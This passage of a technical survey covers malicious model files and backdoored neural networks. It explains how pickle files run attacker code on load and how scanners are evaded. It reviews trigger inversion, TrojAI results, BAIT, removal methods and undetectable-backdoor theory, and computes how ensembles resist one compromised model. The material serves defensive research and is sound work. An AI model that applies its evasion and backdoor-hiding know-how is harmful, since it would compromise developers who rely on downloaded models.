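Developers often save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the stored object, and loading the file means running that program. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The loader reads an instruction that names a Python function, and fetches that function.
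2. It reads more instructions, which supply the values to pass to the function.
3. The next instruction tells it to call the function with those values and keep the result.
4. It carries on until the program ends, then hands over the finished object, normally the model.

In a legitimate file, the function might turn stored bytes back into a table of weights. An attacker instead names a function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs at step 3, before the developer has a model to test. The rest of the file can still build a working model, so the developer may not notice anything wrong.

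A safetensors file contains no such program. It starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loader copies the weights into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits found the format secure. The loader also rejects a file if the listed blocks do not exactly fill the space after the list, so an attacker cannot attach a program to the end of the file, which was the method used in the GGUF attack.

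This protection covers only the weights file. The same repository can include Python files, a configuration file and a chat template, and an attacker could exploit the Transformers flaw through the configuration file. Safetensors also stores weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle models in March 2025, while 21% contained only pickle models. This second group had over 400 million downloads a month. Many publishers who switch to safetensors also keep the old pickle file in the repository. These figures are more than a year and a half old, but downloads of pickle models were rising at the time.

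### Scanners and restricted loaders

Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it references with a list of dangerous ones. Attackers can evade these scanners by using a function that is not on the list or by compressing the file in a way the scanner cannot unpack. A restricted loader instead calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has included one since 2022 and now uses it by default.

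An approved list can block legitimate models that need functions not on it. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, and in 219 of them (15.4%), PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked at least one model. Some libraries therefore turn the restricted loader off, including flair, a language-processing library with a model that has been downloaded over a million times.

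PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list of approved functions for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to find which functions the library's own models need, and it blocks the rest. A model that refers to a blocked function but never uses it can still load.

Ali and Case later tested more tools on the same 336 models. Their own tool, ModelShield, runs each model in isolation and looks for harmful actions such as sending a private key to an outside server. The results from both papers are:

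| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models wrongly flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | List of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | List of dangerous functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One approved list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An approved list for each library | 84 | 51 |
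| ModelShield | Runs the model and records its actions | 47 | 0 |

Of the 37 models that ModelShield missed, 23 did no harm in a test run, so its score understates its performance. But a test run can also miss code that activates only on a particular input, just as an accuracy test misses a backdoor when the test data doesn't include its trigger.

The file scanners did less well on the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it found the 41, so any models it missed were not counted. Even so, PickleScan is part of Hugging Face's own checks, and one malicious model in the sample stayed up for three days before ModelShield found it.

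A clean scan shows that a file contains nothing the scanner recognises as malicious. A restricted loader gives a stronger guarantee because it lets the file call only approved functions while loading. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that does damage by combining approved functions, but they don't rule one out. Neither method tests what the model has learned, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors in the weights from the threats PickleBall addresses.

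Warnings also do little if developers ignore them. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of their flagged models in 5,040 GitHub repositories. These counts somewhat overstate the danger, since the most referenced model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. False alarms may be part of the reason developers ignore warnings. Hugging Face's scanner marks the popular flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to determine that the model was harmless.

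### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Scanners and loaders deal with what is in a file. Other checks deal with where it came from and whether anyone has changed it.

In hash pinning, a developer records the hash of a version they have examined and refuses to load any other. On Hugging Face, they can do this by naming the exact revision of a repository. A developer who had pinned the first version of the GGUF models with the hidden program would never have received the altered template, which appeared days later. They would still have had the hidden program on their disk, because it was in the file from the start. A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed, and the mismatch in the Caffe Model Zoo shows that hashes help little when nobody checks them.

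A cryptographic signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed those exact files. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal to sign models this way, along with records of how each one was made.

Signing would help most if someone broke into the repository itself. An intruder who can replace a model can also replace the hash displayed beside it, but cannot forge the publisher's signature. Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

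A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. The people behind the fake Qwen2 models could have given every one a valid signature, and a user would have had to notice that the signer was not the Qwen team. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a backdoored model, for example after fine-tuning a model that already had the backdoor. Any change to a file invalidates its signature, so a volunteer who compresses a signed model has to sign the result again, and users then have to rely on the volunteer.

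A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the training data and the software. Hugging Face already offers a small part of this, a tag that names the model an uploader started from. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to connect 136 flagged models with 419 fine-tuned descendants. A full list would let developers check quickly whether they depend on a model that has turned out to be malicious. It would also help someone building an ensemble to see whether two members share an ancestor. But the supplier writes the list and can leave things out, and even a signed list may be inaccurate because the signature only proves who made it.

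### Why an ensemble does not stop malicious code

Malicious code runs while the models are loading, so the attacker may have the developer's passwords before the models vote on any input. If all the models run in the same process, the code can also change the other models' weights or replace the ensemble's final answer.

Adding members makes this risk larger. Suppose each file has a probability $p$ of containing malicious code, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ files contains it is

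$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which is close to $np$ when $p$ is small. At the rate that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, a developer who picked five models at random would have about a one in 500 chance of loading a malicious one, compared with one in 2,600 for a single model. Real developers do not pick at random, and many of them choose well-known publishers, so the true risk is probably lower. The comparison still holds. To win a hard vote among five members, an attacker needs three of them to give the wrong answer, but one file is enough to run code.

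Developers can limit the damage by running each model in its own isolated environment, with no access to the network or to passwords. Malicious code could then change only that model's answers, which the other models might outvote as they might those of any compromised model. This works only if the code cannot escape the environment. One version of the fake Qwen2 attack included a script that could break out of a container, a common form of isolation, and take over the server.

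An altered chat template, by contrast, affects only the language model it comes with. If the combined models only answer questions, the others may outvote the altered one. But if the altered model can run commands on its own, it may carry out the attacker's instruction before the system compares any answers.

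## Finding and removing a backdoor in the weights

A developer who has downloaded one suspicious model usually has its weights and a small set of correctly labelled examples, but not the trigger or a clean copy for comparison. They can look for signs of a backdoor, try to remove one without knowing whether it exists, or try to block its effect while the model runs. Each approach often works in tests, but none can prove that a model is clean.

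### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-known test, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, treats a trigger as a shortcut to the attacker's target class. Making a clean network read every sign as a speed limit would require changing a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network a small sticker is enough, so the smallest change that leads to the target class is no larger than the attacker's trigger.

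The method describes a candidate trigger with a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original. Adding the candidate to a picture $x$ gives

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta,$$

calculated pixel by pixel. For each class $t$, the developer then takes a set $X$ of clean pictures and solves

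$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(F_\theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,t\big) \;+\; \beta\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is low when the model puts the altered pictures in class $t$. In the second, $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The software adjusts $\beta$ during the search so that the candidate trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures. The search changes only the trigger, not the model's weights.

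The result is one mask size $s_t$ per class. To decide whether the smallest is abnormally small, the method compares each size with the median, $\tilde{s}$, and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of all the distances $|s_t - \tilde{s}|$:

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index $a_t$ is above 2.

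Suppose a network sorts signs into seven classes and the masks cover 14, 62, 70, 75, 80, 84 and 91 pixels. The median is 75. The distances from it are 61, 13, 5, 0, 5, 9 and 16, and the median distance is 9. The first class has an index of $61/(1.4826\times 9)\approx 4.6$, so the test flags it. The class with the next smallest mask has an index of about 1.0. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would put the first class only 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

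With this formula, the test can never flag anything in a model with only two classes, such as a spam filter. The two masks are always equally far from the median, so both indices are always 0.67.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored image models. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In a network that recognised 1,283 faces, however, the test flagged 23 classes that were not targets along with the real target. That search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours with a version that stopped early on unlikely classes.

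The reconstructed trigger may not match the attacker's. In four of the models, it appeared in the right place but was somewhat smaller. In the other two, the search found a different pattern that activated the same backdoor, in one case covering about 311 pixels instead of 3,481. An inexact reconstruction is good enough to detect a backdoor, but a developer who removes the reconstructed trigger's effect can't assume that the original trigger has stopped working.

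### Triggers the search misses

The test looks for a small, fixed pattern, so an attacker can avoid it by using another kind of trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods fail on triggers like a change in an image's style. The faint trigger in TransTroj would probably also be hard to detect, since its mask would cover the whole picture instead of a small part.

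*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution and misses even the simple patches it was meant to find. It can also find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody attacked. For one model's "airplane" class, the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, so the model classified it correctly.

The most important result for reused models comes from *BadEncoder* (2021), which put a backdoor in a pretrained image encoder, the part that turns pictures into features, and then trained classifiers on top of it as a developer would. Every classifier had an anomaly index below 2, so the test missed the backdoor. The test also cannot examine the encoder alone, because an encoder has no classes to search through.

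### Reading the weights and activations

Weight analysis doesn't need any inputs. The developer collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the average, spread and largest values, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Much of the evidence on this approach comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast but less reliable on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

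The classifier also needs reference models similar to the suspicious one. Detection is easier when all of these models come from the same known original, because the developer can subtract the original's weights and examine only the changes. Someone who has only one model of unknown origin has no reference models and no original weights to subtract.

Other methods look at activations, the values inside the network while it processes an input. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, group training examples by these values to find the doctored ones. However, a person who downloads a finished model seldom has its training data. In TrojAI, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations could detect backdoor behaviour, often best in the early and middle layers. Their performance depended heavily on how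 the testers had planted the attacker's output. Such classifiers also need examples of the behaviour to learn from.

### The TrojAI test rounds

TrojAI tested backdoor detectors on models that the detectors' developers had never seen. Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round, they published some models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted their detection software, and NIST ran it on the secret models with no network connection. In later rounds, the testers published fewer models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

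The testers tried to make all the models accurate, so that a detector could not succeed by spotting badly trained ones. They also trained many from scratch, which made weight analysis harder because there was no common original model whose weights could be subtracted.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table gives the best trigger-inversion score for each round that Reese and colleagues list, next to the scores from one team's weight analysis. Where there were several rounds, it gives the trigger-inversion scores as a range.

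| Kind of model | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86–0.93 | not listed |
| Object detectors | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Smaller language models (sentiment, names, questions, summaries) | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Game-playing and navigation agents | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | not listed |

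These scores slightly overstate how well trigger inversion works, because the list includes only the rounds in which it worked acceptably, which were somewhat more than half of the total. In the image rounds, detectors that did well on one set of models often did badly on the next, and a method built for images needed substantial rework before it could handle text.

False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models can learn shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. A developer might want to know about them, but they aren't evidence that the supplier is malicious.

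False alarms would matter more outside the laboratory, where presumably far fewer than half of models have backdoors. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990, so less than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

### Detecting backdoors in large language models

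A language model can produce almost any text, so a defender has no short list of classes to try. BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's two rounds on detection in large language models, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence links each word of the sentence strongly to the next. BAIT therefore tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word, adds it to ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model consistently continues with the same text at unusually high probability. If it does, that text is probably the target output.

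The BAIT paper reports an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Five methods that searched jointly for a trigger and a target averaged 0.61. BAIT suits backdoors with a fixed output, such as a slogan or a malicious command. It seems less suited to backdoors that make the model write insecure code or become generally harmful, because the words differ each time.

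The perfect scores for large language models in the table come from only 12 test models, whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. On smaller question-answering models, less reliable backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. Detecting less reliable backdoors matters because they can still be dangerous.

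Despite the high scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem. They point to the vast number of possible inputs and to triggers that are ideas or conversational contexts instead of particular words. The triggers in the rounds were much easier than these.

### Removing a backdoor

Because detection is unreliable, a developer may prefer to assume that every downloaded model has a backdoor and try to remove it. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model further on clean data. Pruning deletes neurons that contribute little on clean inputs, in the hope that these include the ones that detect the trigger. Distillation trains the suspicious model, or a new one, to imitate a teacher model on clean inputs, so that only the normal behaviour carries over. The developer can also mix in the weights of other models.

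Pruning makes sense because Gu and colleagues found neurons that detect the sticker, but it can also damage the rest of the network. When Wang, Yao and colleagues pruned a traffic-sign network this way, its performance dropped rapidly. A developer who has reconstructed the trigger can prune more precisely by checking which neurons respond to it. In the same group's tests, the most responsive 1% of neurons in one layer were enough to keep the backdoor working.

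For large language models, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, propose planting more backdoors. Their method, Locphylax, has two stages:

1. The developer trains the suspicious model to give a harmless fixed answer to two triggers of the developer's own. An extra loss term pulls the model's internal representations of the two triggers together. In the experiments, inputs with the attacker's unknown trigger moved to the same region and began to produce the harmless answer too.
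2. The developer fine-tunes the model to give correct answers to inputs with the known triggers. This also corrects its response to the unknown one, since the model now treats them alike.

The table shows attack success rates on a sentiment-classification task, averaged over three kinds of trigger:

| Treatment | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
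| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed under any of these treatments, so a developer who only fine-tuned the Llama model would have seen nothing wrong while the backdoor still worked nine times in ten. Locphylax did much better, though it left some triggers working in up to 9.2% of cases. Overwriting one backdoor with another was much less reliable in Huang and colleagues' agents. The extra loss term and second stage may explain part of the difference, but classifying sentiment is also much simpler than working as an agent with tools.

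TrojAI's removal rounds gave a less encouraging picture. They used a score called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that a treatment removes by the share of normal performance that it keeps:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

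where ASR is the attack success rate. A treatment can't score well by destroying the model. On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. A system that corrected activations as the model ran scored above 0.9, but its makers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored. For large language models, the best entry on the leaderboard in late 2024 scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

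A developer can also disrupt a backdoor while the model is running, without changing the weights. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, noticed that when a backdoor activates, the model's attention (how much it draws on each earlier word) tends to concentrate on very few words. Their system, TIARA, detects unusually concentrated attention and spreads it out. Across three language models, four attacks and three tasks, TIARA lowered the average attack success rate from 96.9% to 11.5%. Performance on clean tasks fell by at most 3.8 percentage points, and answers took about 13% longer.

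The best retraining method reached 10.0%, but it used 10,000 clean examples in each setting, and the model lost up to 6.7 points. TIARA was weakest on a reasoning model, whose attention is often concentrated for legitimate reasons. The attack still succeeded 14.1% of the time on that model.

### How researchers test defences

Published success rates probably overstate how well defences would work in practice. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most tests used visible patches and falsely labelled training data, an old and fairly conspicuous attack.

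Hardly any of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and designs around it. This omission is serious for model repositories, where an attacker can download the published defence and keep adjusting the model until it passes. The papers also rarely reported running time or memory use, so developers often can't tell whether they have the computing resources to run a defence.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with representative defences and five attacks. The defences' performance varied greatly with the setup, and good results on the small datasets did not carry over to the harder ones. They found code for about 80% of the papers, so others can repeat such checks.

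### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, even better tests can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve anyone who changes the last few digits of the requested amount in a particular way, then charge applicants to use it.

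Let $h$ be a model from honest training, $\tilde{h}$ one from the attacker's training, and $D$ a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \;\text{is negligibly small}.$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. A test with unlimited time could still succeed. What the theorem guarantees depends on what the tester can see:

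- If the tester can only query the model, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it does. Finding even one input on which it differs from the original would amount to forging a signature. Someone who reads the model's internals might notice the checking mechanism.
- If the tester has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only particular methods, namely random Fourier features (an older technique that trains a simple model on randomly generated features) and a network with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly but replaces the random numbers at the start with specially chosen ones. Telling the two apart would mean solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

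The second result rules out a general method for finding backdoors that is certain to work on every kind of model, but it does not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor from full inspection in a modern language model. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues built signature backdoors that survive it. They leave open whether backdoors hidden from full inspection can also be made to survive further training.

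Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker cannot achieve this kind of secrecy with the common method of planting a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training process has to learn from those examples which inputs contain the trigger, so a defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same process and learn the same rule. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction.

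The theorem is of limited use to someone who downloads a model, because it doesn't cover a publisher who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. The defender also needs many examples with the trigger, which are hard to get before an attack.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to disable a backdoor even if it is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input, so that the model processes many slightly different versions of it and the precise change the attacker made loses its effect. This defence does not require knowing whether a backdoor exists. A later reply, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), also aims to remove backdoors without detecting them.

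The noise has to be somewhat larger than the attacker's change, so the developer needs to know how large that change can be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can choose a trigger that withstands it. If the trigger is large, the noise needed to disable it may also ruin the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

Combining models from different suppliers is another defense that does not require the developer to know which model has a backdoor, or whether any of them does. It works regardless of the trigger's size, as long as enough of the other models still answer correctly when the trigger is present.

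## When a vote overrules one compromised model

The number of clean models needed to overrule a compromised one depends on how the system combines their answers. Under some rules, one compromised model can determine the result on its own.

### The case for voting

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* argues for voting because a backdoor, unlike an adversarial example, works only in a model that someone has tampered with. To win a vote, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, which is unlikely if they come from unrelated suppliers. Besides a majority vote, the review suggests accepting an answer only if all the models agree.

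The review proposes both rules without testing them. An attacker could undermine the vote by uploading several compromised models under different names, or by choosing a trigger that already affects clean models. The review calls such triggers "ghost" backdoors because they make a clean model misclassify many inputs, though less reliably than a real trigger does. TransTroj, the image attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues, tunes its trigger on a clean model before planting the backdoor, so the trigger might also make some clean models vote for the attacker's chosen class.

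### When the right answer wins a hard vote

Suppose $k$ members of an ensemble are compromised and all respond to the same trigger by voting for the target class $t$. Let $h_y$ be the number of clean members that still give the right answer $y$, and $h_t$ the number that choose the target class by mistake. The right answer beats the target class if

$$h_y > h_t + k.$$

It also has to beat every other wrong answer, but the attacker adds no votes to those.

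The same condition can be stated using the votes on the input without the trigger. Each vote that the trigger moves from the right answer to the target class shrinks the margin between them by two. The right answer still wins after $k$ such changes if its original margin was more than $2k$. If all members originally choose the right answer, a group of three can withstand one changed vote, and a group of five can withstand two. If half or more of the members are compromised, the right answer can't win outright even when every clean member is correct.

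Clean models also make mistakes. Suppose three models sort pictures into ten classes and one of them is compromised. Each clean model is right 90% of the time, even with the trigger present, and its mistakes are independent of the other's and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. It then picks the target class by chance 1.1% of the time. On triggered pictures:

- Both clean models are right in $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of cases, and the right answer wins by two votes to one.
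- At least one clean model picks the target class in $1-(1-0.1/9)^2 \approx 2.2\%$ of cases, and the attacker wins.
- All three models give different answers in 16.7% of cases. If the system breaks ties at random, the attacker wins a third of these, which raises the attack success rate to about 7.8%.
- In the remaining 0.1%, both clean models make the same mistake and outvote the compromised one with another wrong answer.

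If the trigger always works, a developer who used only the compromised model would get the attacker's answer every time. The table extends the calculation to five models. The last two columns are for a system that answers only if more than half of its models agree.

| Models | Compromised | Right answer wins outright | Attacker wins, ties broken at random | Attacker wins, majority required | No answer, majority required |
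|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 81.0% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 98.1% | 0.7% | 0.07% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 72.9% | 16.2% | 3.3% | 23.8% |

Going from three models to five helps a great deal if only one is compromised, but it leaves the developer worse off if the two extra models include a second one with the same backdoor.

The attacker's chances also depend on the number of classes. In a task with two classes, such as spam filtering, every mistake by a clean model is a vote for the attacker. If one model is compromised and the other two are each right 90% of the time, the attacker would win 19% of the time. A trigger can also make clean models less accurate, as the yellow square did in Gu and colleagues' tests, where the clean network was right 82.0% of the time. With two clean networks of that accuracy, three classes and the same assumptions about mistakes, the attacker would win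 17% of the time outright, or 22% if ties were broken at random. Real models do not make their mistakes independently, so the actual figures would differ.

### Refusing to answer

Requiring a majority prevents the attacker from winning ties, but it leaves some inputs unanswered. With three models in the ten-class example, the system would leave 16.7% of triggered inputs unanswered. It would leave only about 2.5% of ordinary inputs unanswered if the compromised model is as accurate as the others when the trigger is absent.

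Requiring all three models to agree reduces the attacker's chance of success to 1 in 8,100, because both clean models would have to pick the target class by mistake. But the compromised model can then block the right answer whenever the trigger is present, so the system refuses almost every triggered input. It would also answer only about 73% of ordinary inputs.

Refusing to answer is safe only if someone or something else can take over. A bank can pass a loan application to an employee, but a self-driving car approaching a stop sign has to act. An attacker may also want the system to stop answering.

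### Soft voting

A classifier normally computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Soft voting can average either the logits or the probabilities, and the choice makes a large difference under attack.

Take a task with two classes and list the score for the right answer first. Two clean members give the logits $(2, 0)$ and the compromised member gives $(-10, 10)$. The averages are

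$$\left(\frac{2+2-10}{3},\; \frac{0+0+10}{3}\right) \approx (-2,\; 3.33).$$

The target class wins even though two of the three members chose the right answer. It would take eleven clean members with these scores to outweigh the compromised one, and the attacker could then train the compromised model to give even larger logits.

*Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging logits selects the same class as the geometric mean of the probabilities, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If one model gives the right answer a probability close to zero, the product is also close to zero, so any single model can prevent the ensemble from choosing an answer.

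When we average the probabilities of $n$ members, one member can change the average for any class by at most $1/n$, however large its logits. Suppose two clean members have logits of $(2, 0)$, so each gives the right answer 88%, while the compromised member gives it practically 0%. The right answer now wins by 59% to 41%.

If each of the $k$ compromised members gives the target class a probability of 1, the right answer beats it when

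$$\sum_{i\,\text{clean}} \big(p_i(y)-p_i(t)\big) > k,$$

where $p_i(y)$ and $p_i(t)$ are clean member $i$'s probabilities for the right answer and the target class. This is the condition for hard voting with probabilities in place of votes.

A confident compromised model can still outweigh two less confident clean ones when the vote averages probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and both clean models are 70% confident in the right answer. Their margins over the target class sum to $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, which is less than the compromised model's margin of 1, so the target class wins by 53% to 47%. Hard voting would have given the right answer by two votes to one. For the right answer to win under averaging, the clean models' average confidence must be above 75%. The threshold can be lower with more classes, because the clean models' remaining probability may be spread over many wrong answers.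 With ten classes and the remaining 30% spread evenly, the clean models' margins sum to 1.33 and the right answer wins.

Soft voting does better than hard voting when the clean models that are wrong are also unsure. Suppose four clean models join one compromised model in a two-class task. Two clean models give the right answer a probability of 95%, and the other two give it 45%. Those last two and the compromised model vote for the target class, which wins the hard vote three to two. In the soft vote, the clean models' margins for the right answer sum to $0.9+0.9-0.1-0.1=1.6$. The compromised model can subtract at most 1, so the right answer wins.

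Averaging logits can improve accuracy, which gives developers a reason to do it despite the risk. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined audio and video models on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy for every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging the unadjusted probabilities gave the lowest. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes averaging probabilities as more reasonable, because different networks may produce logits on different scales. A compromise is to rescale each model's logits using validation data and then average the resulting probabilities. This bounds each model's influence, and it ranked second in accuracy in the 2026 experiments.

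### Bounded and unbounded influence

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, studied the same contrast in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without sharing their data. In the usual version, each participant sends in a set of weights and a server averages them. If one of $N$ participants knows what the others will send, it can make the average equal any weights $\tilde{w}$ it likes by sending

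$$N\tilde{w} - \sum_{\text{others}} w_i.$$

If participants send probabilities instead, they can't do this. Each set of probabilities has to add up to 1, so the straight-line distance between any two sets is at most $\sqrt{2}$.

In a test with 20 participants, the version that averaged their weights collapsed when 10% of them sent random weights. In the other version, participants shared predictions, which the server used to train its own model. That version lost very little accuracy when 45% of participants sent random labels. These were crude attempts to ruin the model, not backdoors, and Roux and colleagues then designed attacks that did more damage to the second version.

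Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, tested CoPur, an earlier defence that tries to repair corrupted logits before combining them. The logits proved fragile, and CoPur's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to the level of guessing when four of 17 models were corrupted instead of one, or when the attackers made their logits 16 times larger.

### Medians and trimmed means

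Another way to limit outliers is to replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean. For each class, the median rule takes the middle value of the members' probabilities, and the trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest and averages the rest. *FedRDF* (2024) credits both rules to Yin and colleagues (2018), who proposed them for combining model weights in federated learning.

In the example where both clean models are 70% confident, the median is 0.7 for the right answer and 0.3 for the target class, so the right answer wins. With three members, dropping the highest and lowest values gives the same result. The median does not improve on hard voting here, because the two rules always choose the same class when there are two classes and an odd number of members.

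Such rules produce something close to the average that the models would have given without corruption. Dhasade and colleagues point out that this may not be close enough. If the uncorrupted average gives one class 50% and another 49%, a tiny error can reverse them. They proved that the trimmed mean gives the same answer as the uncorrupted average if the leading class is ahead by at least

$$2\sigma\left(\frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right).$$

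Here $n$ is the number of models, $f$ is the number of corrupted ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, without corruption, of the models' probabilities for the class on which they differ most. With 17 models and four corrupted, the lead must be about 5.6 times $\sigma$. With three models and one corrupted, it must be 9.9 times $\sigma$, so a standard deviation of five percentage points would require a lead of almost 50 points. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the right answer often wins with a smaller lead.

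In one set of experiments, 17 copies of an image model, each fine-tuned on different data, classified photographs into 100 classes. Four of the copies gave corrupted outputs. Under the most damaging of six attacks, accuracy was 39.3% with the ordinary average of probabilities, 41.7% with the median and 44.9% with the trimmed mean. A neural network trained to combine the outputs under attack reached 49.6%. Under a milder attack, the median was less accurate than the ordinary average (65.8% compared with 78.8%) because the median also discards useful information from the uncorrupted models.

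These attackers were stronger than a typical backdoor attacker. In the most damaging attack, they knew the combining rule and could choose new outputs for every picture. Someone who uploads a backdoored model has to set its behaviour in advance, usually without knowing which other models it will be combined with.

### Guarantees from splitting the training data

Some voting systems come with a proof that a certain amount of poisoned data cannot change an answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into separate parts, train one model on each part and take a hard vote. A fixed formula computed from each example decides which part it goes into, so an attacker who adds or removes one example affects only one part and at most one vote. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker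 adds or removes no more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1-v_2-b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

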